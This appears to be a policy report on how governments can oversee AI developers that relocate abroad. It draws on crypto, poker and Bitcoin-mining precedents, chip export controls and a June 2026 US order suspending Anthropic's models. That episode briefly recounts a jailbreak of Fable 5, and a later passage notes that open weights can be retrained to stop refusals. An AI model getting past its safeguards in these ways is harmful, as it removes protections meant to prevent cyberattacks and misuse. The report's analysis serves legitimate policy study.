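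India also gave customers a reason to go abroad. In 2022 it introduced a tax on income from crypto and a 1 percent tax on each transfer, which registered exchanges generally had to collect. Much of the trading then moved to unregistered foreign exchanges, according to analyses from regulated companies in India. Those companies would gain from lower taxes, but they were also well placed to see their customers leave.

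### Nigeria's bank restrictions

From 2021 to 2023, Nigeria effectively barred banks from dealing with crypto companies, whether licensed or unlicensed. FATF reports that this held back regulated business and pushed users towards offshore platforms.

The likely reason is that companies based in Nigeria needed Nigerian bank accounts more than foreign platforms did. FATF gives no figures for how many users moved, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the claim that they moved appears in a case study of Nigeria's own reforms, and a government has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its earlier policy.

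Nigeria has since begun licensing crypto companies, under a 2025 law that also covers foreign companies marketing to Nigerians. Banks can now help enforce licensing by checking whether a company has a licence and refusing to serve those without one. A country that wanted to cut off payments to unlicensed AI developers would likewise need to offer a licence that a responsible developer could get, or it might drive users to the developers that care least about its rules.

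### Subscriptions, business contracts and cloud bills

Money reaches and leaves an AI developer in four main ways, and a government would need different tools for each.

Consumer subscriptions are the payments most like poker deposits, since people pay small amounts by card or through an app store. Card companies have already cut off at least one AI service, Civitai, a site where people share AI models and generate images. It is funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor in May 2025, after the publication had repeatedly shown that people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

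Civitai told users that card payments would stop on 23 May, but its card processor withdrew a day early. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai blamed payment companies that treat generative AI as high risk, especially where a site allows sexual content. It planned to accept crypto within days and American bank transfers the following week. It also encouraged users to pay for a year before the cut-off, and said it had "months of runway".

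The pressure changed what Civitai offered but did not close the site. Civitai had already tightened its policies to get specialist processors to talk to it. It also banned models designed to imitate real people, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It later made its safe-for-work version a separate site that accepts cards. A competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted models for generating pornography or depicting celebrities after similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

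Payment companies made these decisions themselves without needing a court order, so they could act quickly and nobody had to show that the sites had broken a law. A government that wanted to use this power would do better to give card networks a public list of unlicensed developers than to ask them to judge which AI services are risky. The list could be short because there are few frontier developers. A merchant code would work less well, because an AI subscription looks much like any other software subscription, and an app-store payment may not show the bank who the developer is.

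Card issuers can also limit what an AI product can do. In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase blocked AI agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). If card issuers blocked agents made by an unlicensed developer abroad, the developer might find it hard to sell them.

Large business customers usually pay by bank transfer under a contract. UIGEA's approach would be weak here, since only the receiving bank has to check a wire transfer and the developer's bank may be abroad. But a government can forbid businesses to buy from an unlicensed developer, whereas UIGEA did not forbid gamblers to bet. Most large companies would obey, because they have auditors, lawyers and assets in the country. It would be harder to stop a small foreign company that resells the developer's model under its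 own name, much as the fake flower shops resold poker.

Developers pay cloud companies for computing. A government with power over a cloud company can order it to stop the service, so it has little need to interfere with the payment. The bills may be more useful as information, because they indicate how much compute a developer is using. But they will not show all of it, since cloud companies have sometimes invested in developers partly by giving them computing credit, which does not pass through a bank as a payment.

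### Freezing assets and limiting investment

A frontier developer depends on investors far more than any poker site did, and the United States has two main ways to interfere with that investment.

One option is to freeze the developer's assets under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that Redwood also relied on. Once the president has declared a national emergency, the Treasury can put a foreign company on its list of blocked parties. American banks must then freeze any of the company's property they hold, and Americans need permission to do business with it. The company still owns the property but can't use it. Because the law targets foreign interests, re-registering abroad would make a developer's assets easier to freeze.

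A freeze also affects companies outside the United States that want to keep using dollars. Binance's 2023 settlement with American authorities included nearly $1 billion for breaking sanctions, and its guilty plea covered violations of IEEPA. FATF notes that two exchanges on the Treasury's list, Suex and Garantex, had operated through accounts at Binance. Most foreign banks and investors would probably avoid a blocked AI developer rather than risk such a penalty. Yet Binance became the largest exchange in the world before it paid any penalty, so the threat does not deter everyone.

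The other tool is to restrict what Americans may invest in. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from many new investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Americans must notify the Treasury of investments involving models above 10<sup>23</sup>. These thresholds suit oversight of frontier developers because they depend on the size of the training run, so they would spare a small company that makes apps. But the Treasury wrote the rule to slow China's military and technological progress, so it would not stop an American fund from financing a developer that had moved to the Gulf to avoid a safety law.

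A government could write a similar rule for developers that refuse oversight, wherever they are. It would work best if several rich countries adopted it together, since a developer that lost American investors could otherwise look for money in Europe, Japan or the Gulf.

Both tools can make a developer stop, but neither lets a regulator find out what the developer is doing. A government could get more from a freeze by offering to lift it on conditions, as American prosecutors did when they gave Full Tilt back the use of its domain name. The government might release a developer's funds once inspectors had access to its models and test results.

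### AI activity that does not depend on payments

Payment controls are little more effective than website blocking against open-weight models, since downloading them is free. Civitai's users could not pay by card after May 2025, but they kept any models they had already downloaded. A freeze may not help either. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to block the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the source of crypto payments, because nobody could own them. A developer may keep some rights in the weights it publishes, so a court could decide differently about an open-weight model.

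A government-funded developer does not need subscribers or private investors. It may still need to pay for foreign chips and cloud services, but a state has many more ways to make such payments than PokerStars had. Cutting off a private developer could even push it to take money from a government that other countries trust less.

Timing also limits what a government can do about a private developer. A developer that has raised $20 billion and spends $10 billion a year can train models for two years without any revenue. Its government could freeze any of that money still in a cooperative country's banks, but not what the developer has already spent on chips and data centres. Restrictions on new investment would come too late.

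## Controlling chips, data centres and model weights

Computers are much harder to move abroad than money, so a government that acts too late to keep a developer's money in the country may still be able to keep its computers there. Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent because it also depends on specialised computers and cheap power. China had the largest share of the industry when it banned mining in 2021.

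### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing. About every ten minutes, one miner wins and receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. A country's share of the world's hashrate shows roughly how much of the mining happens there.

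Most miners join pools, which combine their members' work and divide the rewards. A pool can see the internet address that each member appears to connect from. Researchers at Cambridge used such data from four pools to estimate each country's share of bitcoin mining up to January 2022. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives their figures from before China's ban, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022) gives those from after it. Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, publishes the most regular estimates for recent years in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025) and its later editions (Philpot, 2026).

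| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021, just after the ban | About 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Luxor |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | Luxor |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Luxor |

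China's share of mining was already falling quickly before the ban, and Chinese miners were used to moving. Each year many took their machines from Xinjiang, which has coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap. In 2020 this migration raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9 percent to 61.1 percent.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's Bitcoin hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, when China's ban on mining took effect. Between April and the end of August, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent, and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent.

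These shares make the migration look larger than it was. If China's 46 percent had disappeared and no machines had moved, the American share would still have risen to about 31 percent (16.8 divided by the remaining 54). Russia's would have risen to almost 13 percent, more than it actually did. The absolute figures are better evidence that the United States was gaining machines, because its hashrate rose from 26.2 EH/s in June to 42.7 EH/s in August. Some of these machines came from China, but others were new. An American mining executive told The Information that Chinese miners were selling their machines second-hand or moving them to places like Kazakhstan, while North American miners were all buying new ones.

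Mining in China probably never fell to zero. Cambridge's researchers thought it unlikely that miners could have built hidden sites for 30 EH/s in a month. They believe many Chinese miners kept going and used VPNs to appear to be abroad, then became confident enough to connect through Chinese addresses again. The same data showed suspiciously large shares for Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mining.

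The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has published no later figure for China, and its *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ended at January 2022 in a copy stored in March 2026. Luxor estimates shares by combining pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run, as Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share higher in late 2025, at 15 to 20 percent, according to a Reuters report in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

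The same report has evidence that doesn't depend on where miners appear to be. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. A source at a manufacturer said that some local governments had built too many data centres, leaving cheap electricity and computing capacity for miners. Officials there may have had little reason to look for miners.

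China still enforces the ban from time to time. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported in December 2025 that about 100 EH/s was going offline, including at least 400,000 machines. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) estimated the loss at about 20 EH/s, because the largest falls that day were in pools that serve North America. Luxor's estimate for China fell from 145 to 125 EH/s over the following quarter, which fits the lower figure.

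Luxor estimated that China had about 115 EH/s by mid-2026. Before the ban it can't have had much more than 90, since the whole world's hashrate was only about 200. The increase doesn't mean that China has more machines than before, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity. The two estimates also use different methods. But even though China is a powerful state and mining uses bulky, power-hungry equipment, the country was still the world's third-largest miner five years after the ban.

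Some of the countries that received the miners later restricted them. Kazakhstan suffered repeated power cuts in late 2021, then raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. By the third quarter of 2026 it had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. A specialist whom Philpot quotes attributes the rise to the state, which runs most of the country's mining. A government that bans private companies from training large models might likewise exempt itself.

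### How an AI cluster differs from a Bitcoin mine

The comparison with AI is weakest at the point that matters most for hiding, because mining machines can work alone.

| | Bitcoin mining machine | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A box that one person can carry | Tens of thousands of chips or more |
| Power | About 3 kilowatts | Often hundreds of megawatts |
| Networking | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links between the chips |
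| Resale | Useful only for mining | Chips that many kinds of company want |

The power figure for mining comes from the claim that 400,000 machines in Xinjiang used 1.3 gigawatts, or about 3 kilowatts each. A miner can put a few of these machines in a shed beside a small hydroelectric dam. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Chinese miners hid mainly by scattering their machines across small sites and using electricity from outside the public grid.

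A developer could not easily scatter a frontier training run across distant sites in this way. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links would leave them waiting most of the time. Researchers have trained smaller models across distant sites, so this obstacle may shrink. For now, a cluster large enough for frontier training needs a very large power connection, which the electricity company knows about, and a cooling system that satellites can often see. Frontier training would therefore be much harder to hide than mining.

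Running a finished model is more like crypto mining. Each copy needs only one server or a small group, and the copies don't need to communicate. A developer that lost its large data centre could still serve customers from many small ones.

AI chips are harder to control than mining machines because they are easier to resell. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) explains that a mining chip is useless for anything except the one calculation it is designed to do. An AI chip can train models, run them or do scientific work, so a smuggler can find a buyer in almost any country.

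Crypto miners are also converting their sites to AI computing. Of the power capacity that 49 mining companies reported to Cambridge in mid-2024, less than 0.5% was for AI and similar computing. Two years later, listed miners had announced more than $70 billion of contracts for such work, according to Philpot. They keep the land and the power connection and replace the machines. The chips, networks and cooling are expensive, but a developer looking for a base abroad may find a miner that has already secured electricity, which usually takes the longest.

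### How export controls follow a chip abroad

American export controls apply to a product, so they still cover it after it leaves the country, whereas most laws lose much of their force abroad. The Commerce Department, which administers the controls, can require a licence for a sale between two foreign companies in a country where neither has any American staff.

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a dealer in Malaysia buys it and wants to sell it to a company in China. American rules can apply to the dealer's sale in several ways:

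- An American product remains under the rules wherever it is. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "re-export" and may need a licence, just as the original export did.
- Handing the product to a different user within the same foreign country can also need a licence.
- A foreign product can come under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent.
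- A foreign product with no American parts can still come under the rules if its maker used certain American technology, or a factory that depends on American equipment. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

The United States extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Almost every factory that can make such chips uses American equipment, so under the rule a Chinese company that designs its own chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan may need American permission.

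Few other governments could copy this. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan has the most important chip factories, so each could attach conditions to its exports. A country that only buys chips has no comparable way to control them after they leave the country, though it can still inspect data centres on its own territory.

Export controls can cover technology, including model weights, as well as goods. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. For the next year the United States controlled exports of the chips used to train models but not exports of model weights.

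### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

An export control relies on the seller to know who the real buyer is. Smugglers lie about this, much as the poker companies lied to banks. A front company, based in a country that can buy chips freely, orders a few hundred servers, says it will use them in a local data centre, and ships them on to China with false papers.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand the year before, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That many chips would be enough for a very large cluster, but smuggled chips go to many buyers in small lots. Smuggling can supply a company that wants to run models or train modest ones, but it is poorly suited to a developer that has to replace its whole cluster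 every couple of years.

Prosecutors do catch some smugglers. On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that within months Beijing was discouraging Chinese AI companies from buying the H200, to push them towards Chinese chips.

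Regulators could use chip manufacturers' sales records to spot diverted chips, much as Canaan's accounts exposed crypto mining in China. A buyer can hide its location, but the manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold in each country. If a small country orders far more chips than its data centres could power, some of the chips are probably going elsewhere.

A company can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. The United States closed the simplest form of this route in October 2023 by requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to any company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, is in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company's branch in Singapore is therefore treated much like its parent. The rule doesn't cover a nominally independent company that buys chips on the Chinese company's behalf. It also wouldn't cover a developer that had moved from California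 to the Gulf, because its new headquarters would not be in one of the listed countries. The Commerce Department could restrict sales to that developer by adding it by name to the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence to receive American products.

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia chips without owning them by renting time in a Malaysian data centre and controlling the work from Beijing. No chip enters China, and American rules have generally treated computing over the internet as a service rather than an export. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer is training a model for military use or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning would not cover most commercial customers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to let the department control remote access to chips, but the Senate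 did not act on it.

Renting data-centre capacity is the obvious first step for a developer that wants to escape oversight, since it needs no building permits or shipments. But a regulator can still question the data centre's owner, who has an address, a power contract and a business to lose. American companies own a large share of the world's biggest sites.

### Checking where chips are and who rents them

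A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go there and back:

maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond. Response time is a much better guide to location than the internet addresses that misled Cambridge's researchers. A VPN can make a chip look further away by adding delay, but nothing can make it look closer by speeding up the signal.

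Checking a chip's location by timing its response to a server has two weaknesses. First, the response has to come from the chip itself, so each chip needs a secret key that its owner can't copy to a machine closer to the server. Second, a chip that is offline doesn't respond. A rule would have to treat a missing response as a reason for inspection, even though some honest owners keep their machines offline for security.

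The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make sellers build location checks into advanced chips. Nvidia developed optional software in 2025 that lets customers check their chips' location, but smugglers won't install it. Location checks may also put off honest buyers. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained "backdoors", and other governments may not want American software reporting on machines in their data centres.

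Checking cloud companies' customers would address the rental of computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal was still not a final rule at the start of 2026, and American law did not generally require location checks either.

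Identity checks should work better for frontier training than they have for crypto. An exchange has millions of customers, and most of them look alike. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a cloud company will almost certainly notice it. Learning who is behind the customer will be harder, as it was for the Estonian exchange when a trading firm posed as several private individuals. The check should therefore cover who owns the customer and who pays, and cloud companies should share what they find, since a developer could divide its work between several of them. The American proposal would apply only to American companies and their resellers, so a developer could turn to a cloud company in a country without similar rules.

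### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The United States has used export controls directly against an AI model, in an episode that lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the more capable Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fable was a restricted version of Mythos, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past such safeguards.

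Officials and Anthropic spent much of 12 June on the telephone. That afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night but kept its other models available.

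The government and the company disagree about almost everything that led up to the letter.

| Question | Government officials | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model | It found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes; it brushed off the concerns and would not fix or withdraw the model | No; it never refused to fix anything |
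| What did officials ask for? | Cooperation, for hours | Withdrawal of Fable within 90 minutes, without details in the first call |
| Could officials reach its chief executive? | They were told that he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

The officials' side comes mostly from anonymous sources. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had caused the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report that IAPP quotes. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote under his own name that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned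 Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique described amounted to asking Fable to read particular code and fix its flaws. It said it had never promised perfect safeguards, but had aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow in what it unlocked or very expensive to find, and to detect misuse quickly. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

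Neither side has published the letter or Amazon's report, the two documents that would settle the dispute. The two accounts of the jailbreak may partly describe different things. A technique that exposes only minor flaws in one test could expose serious ones elsewhere, and officials and the company may have disagreed about how far to generalise from the test. According to Anthropic, the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. But the report that prompted the order came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and develops its own.

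On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide, but at first restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations. It said in a statement summarised by MLex (2026) that it would work with the government on wider access.

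The order stopped the models within hours, whereas American prosecutors took four and a half years to shut PokerStars out of the country. It also got the company to change its safeguards. But it was crude, because a concern about one jailbreak led to every customer losing access to two models, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. A developer that had such checks ready could have kept serving Americans.

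The letter's legal form is also open to criticism. Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, issued ten days before the letter arrived, had ruled out compulsory licences. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the letter imposed a licensing system anyway, and with less process. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent procedure set out in law. Developers elsewhere also had reason to pay attention, since the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

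### Did the order drive users to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders defeat their own purpose. A foreign company that depends on an American model has now lost access to it overnight, so it has a reason to choose one that the US government can't switch off. Chinese open-weight models are the easiest alternatives to get.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three events that followed the order were not a coincidence. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

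They also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

These figures can't show that the order caused the shift, because they compare late 2024 with 2026 and the order lasted 18 days in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figure for the weeks just before or after it. They use the growth mainly to argue that three years of chip controls had already failed, but that is also hard to show. The controls began in October 2022, and two years later the Chinese share was still tiny. It then rose as Chinese developers released much better models at low prices, which would have attracted customers with or without export controls.

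OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they want to switch easily between models, often to save money, while many large businesses buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company. The percentages measure text processed rather than money spent, which gives cheap models a larger share than they would have by spending. A share "among the top models" leaves out the rest of the traffic, so it may not be comparable with the earlier figure.

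The announcements are also weak evidence. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before 12 June, so the order can only have affected when the model was released and how it was advertised. Graylin and Rosenwasser name the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think as another system built on Qwen, but it came out in September 2025, nine months before the order.

Tracking individual customers would give better evidence. If the order damaged trust, we would expect foreign companies that had used Fable to have moved more of their work to open-weight models after 30 June than similar American companies did. American customers lost access to the same models for the same days, but they have less reason to fear another order. Researchers could probably test this within a few months using data from a large cloud company.

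The argument is still plausible. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the abrupt withdrawal undercut the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad. Governments and banks choose suppliers for years at a time, so the effects of lost trust would appear slowly. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". A regulator that may have to suspend a model would do less damage if it published its grounds for suspension in advance and gave customers a way to keep essential services running.

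### What remains after a developer publishes the weights

The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights on machines it controlled. If it had published them on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have achieved very little, because thousands of people could have had copies by then.

Publishing the weights also removes the developer's own controls. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly add safeguards. Someone who has the weights can train the model further to stop it refusing dangerous requests, using far less compute than the original training. Publication also makes the model harder to regulate, because American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on weights exempted published models for this reason.

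Publishing a model's weights therefore lets a developer escape oversight more completely than moving abroad does. The developer loses much of its revenue, though, because other companies can sell access to the same model. That makes publication unattractive to a company with huge compute bills, unless a government pays them or the company hopes to earn money another way. Many Chinese developers have accepted that loss of revenue.

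Governments still have some control over the machines that run the model. A model with a trillion weights may fit on a portable drive, but an Nvidia H100 chip holds only 80 gigabytes, so at two bytes per weight it takes 25 chips just to hold the model. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts this to seven, usually with some loss of quality. Seven chips cost too much for most people to buy, but a small company can afford to rent them. A government can require cloud companies to refuse customers who use a particular model for crime, though the companies may not be able to see which model a customer is running. It can also forbid banks, hospitals and app stores from using a model that has failed a safety test.

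A government also keeps control over the next model, because training it still takes a large cluster that the government can find. Chip controls can delay that model even if they do nothing about copies of the current one already in circulation.

Regulators can act most usefully before a model's weights are published, while only the developer has them. A regulator could require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities first, with its safeguards removed, since users will be able to remove them. It can enforce this only against a developer within its reach. If the developer is based in another country and sells nothing to the regulator's residents, probably only the government of the country where it is now based can inspect the model before publication.

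## Taking action against companies and people abroad

To inspect a model before its developer publishes the weights, a government needs power over the developer itself, not only over its customers, banks or chip suppliers. If the developer is abroad, the government can try to get that power by bringing a case against the company or the people who run it. A cross-border case has five steps:

1. Identify the responsible company. An offshore group may consist of dozens of companies, and the one named on its website may own very little.
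2. Find a legal link between that company and the country. Depending on the law, this could be customers, staff, bank accounts or technology.
3. Get evidence, most of which is usually inside the company and may be on servers abroad.
4. Find something the defendant can't afford to lose, such as a large market, access to banks or the freedom to travel.
5. Secure changes that continue after the company has paid its fine.

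American authorities have won cases like this against several offshore crypto exchanges, but each exchange had been open for more than five years before the authorities took any public action.

### When an exchange says to ask another branch

A government can struggle to get records from an exchange even when it knows which exchange to ask. When exchanges in France and Spain told investigators that a customer belonged to another branch, they had to start again in another country. Spain's financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious payments, asked its foreign counterparts for the missing records. FATF reports that this sometimes failed, particularly when the exchange's group worked through small intermediary firms in several countries. Investigators may have to send several requests in turn, and some have waited up to a year for an answer.

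This happened with one family's money in a German drugs case. Police found that about €800,000 in crypto had left an offshore exchange. The exchange said the account came under a country in south-eastern Europe, so the German authorities would need legal assistance through a foreign government. For an account in the name of the suspect's brother, it referred them to a different European country. The money turned out to have come from an account that the suspect's mother had opened with identity papers from a neighbouring country, but that had only ever been accessed from German internet addresses. A German court ordered the assets seized, and the exchange handed them over about four months later, after several reminders.

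In a survey of seven Eurasian countries, several authorities said they got faster answers through the supervisor or financial intelligence unit in an exchange's home country than by writing to the exchange. Exchanges had dismissed direct requests, saying they had no legal duty to reply or that the request was too vague.

An AI regulator would ask for training logs and test results rather than account records, but a developer with research companies in three countries could give the same answers as these exchanges did. After a year of correspondence, the developer would probably have replaced the model the regulator was asking about.

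### Binance, 2017 to 2023

Binance opened on 14 July 2017. American law requires a foreign business that transfers money to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), its settlement with Binance, gives the deadline for registering as 10 January 2018, but Binance never registered. Binance has admitted only the facts in its guilty plea, so some of the details below are FinCEN findings that Binance has not admitted.

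Binance had a strong legal link to the United States. Over a million Americans used its main platform, and more than 100 of its staff worked in the country, including several senior executives. An American company also issued a dollar-pegged digital token for Binance's customers, with more than $23 billion in circulation in November 2022.

In May 2018 Binance told an American authority that it had no business operations in that authority's territory. For its first two years, Binance did not try to block American users. In 2019 it announced that it would block them and opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US. But people connecting from an American internet address could keep using the main platform if they declared that they were not American. Binance accepted these declarations until January 2021, even when it had information that contradicted them.

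Binance had good commercial reasons to keep its largest American customers. At times they paid 15 to 20 percent of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one American customer accounted for 12 percent of all trading on Binance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, executives planned to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies.

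It was harder to say which Binance company was responsible. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued in March 2023 and described a "maze of corporate entities". According to Fortune (2023), it alleged that the structure had confused even Binance's chief strategy officer, who had called Binance a Canadian company. The CFTC avoided having to work out the whole structure by suing three of the companies as parts of a "common enterprise", along with the founder, Changpeng Zhao. FinCEN settled with the same three, on the grounds that one person owned them all and that they ran the exchange together. An AI law that treated the whole group as the provider would likewise spare regulators from proving which company employed the engineers or owned the model's weights.

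The most damaging evidence came from inside Binance. One compliance employee joked in a message that the company needed a banner inviting people who found it too hard to launder drug money. Zhao told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". A plan for warning large customers about police inquiries barred staff from directly telling them to withdraw their money, but suggested that "a strong hint" would be enough. Binance was slow to hand over recordings of meetings at which executives discussed American legal requirements, so prosecutors reduced its credit for cooperating.

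On 21 November 2023 Binance and Zhao pleaded guilty, and Binance settled with several agencies at once.

| Agency | Penalty | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.32 billion, of which $2.51 billion was forfeiture | An independent monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | A monitor for five years and a complete exit from the United States |
| Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office | $968.6 million | Cooperation with FinCEN's monitor |

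These amounts overlap, because the Justice Department agreed to count about $1.8 billion towards what Binance owed the other agencies. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023) covered 1,667,153 apparent breaches of sanctions. The Justice Department found that Binance had knowingly let Americans make $898 million of trades with people in Iran.

Binance's $4.32 billion penalty was about 2.7 times the profit of over $1.6 billion that prosecutors said it made from American users. On these figures alone, the company could expect to profit from breaking the law if it thought the chance of such a penalty was below about 37 percent (1.6 divided by 4.32). The true threshold was probably higher, since American traders also made the exchange more attractive to everyone else. Binance still calls itself the world's largest crypto exchange (McKay, 2026, *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over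 Iran Sanctions*). A developer that broke a safety rule to reach the frontier first might gain an even larger advantage that a fine could not take away.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty and resigned as chief executive. Neither he nor the company has fully explained why they settled. A likely reason is that, as a fugitive, Zhao could not have travelled safely to most rich countries, and few large banks would have worked with his exchange. The leaders of a frontier developer would have at least as much to lose.

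### What happened to Binance's founder and its monitors

Zhao served a four-month prison sentence in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon did not cover the company, whose conviction and monitors stayed in place. The settlement gives the Treasury access to Binance's books, records and systems through a monitor for five years, and Binance could owe a further $150 million if it breaks the terms, according to a Treasury statement published by the IRS. Few other measures used in the betting or crypto cases give a regulator this much access to a foreign company's internal information.

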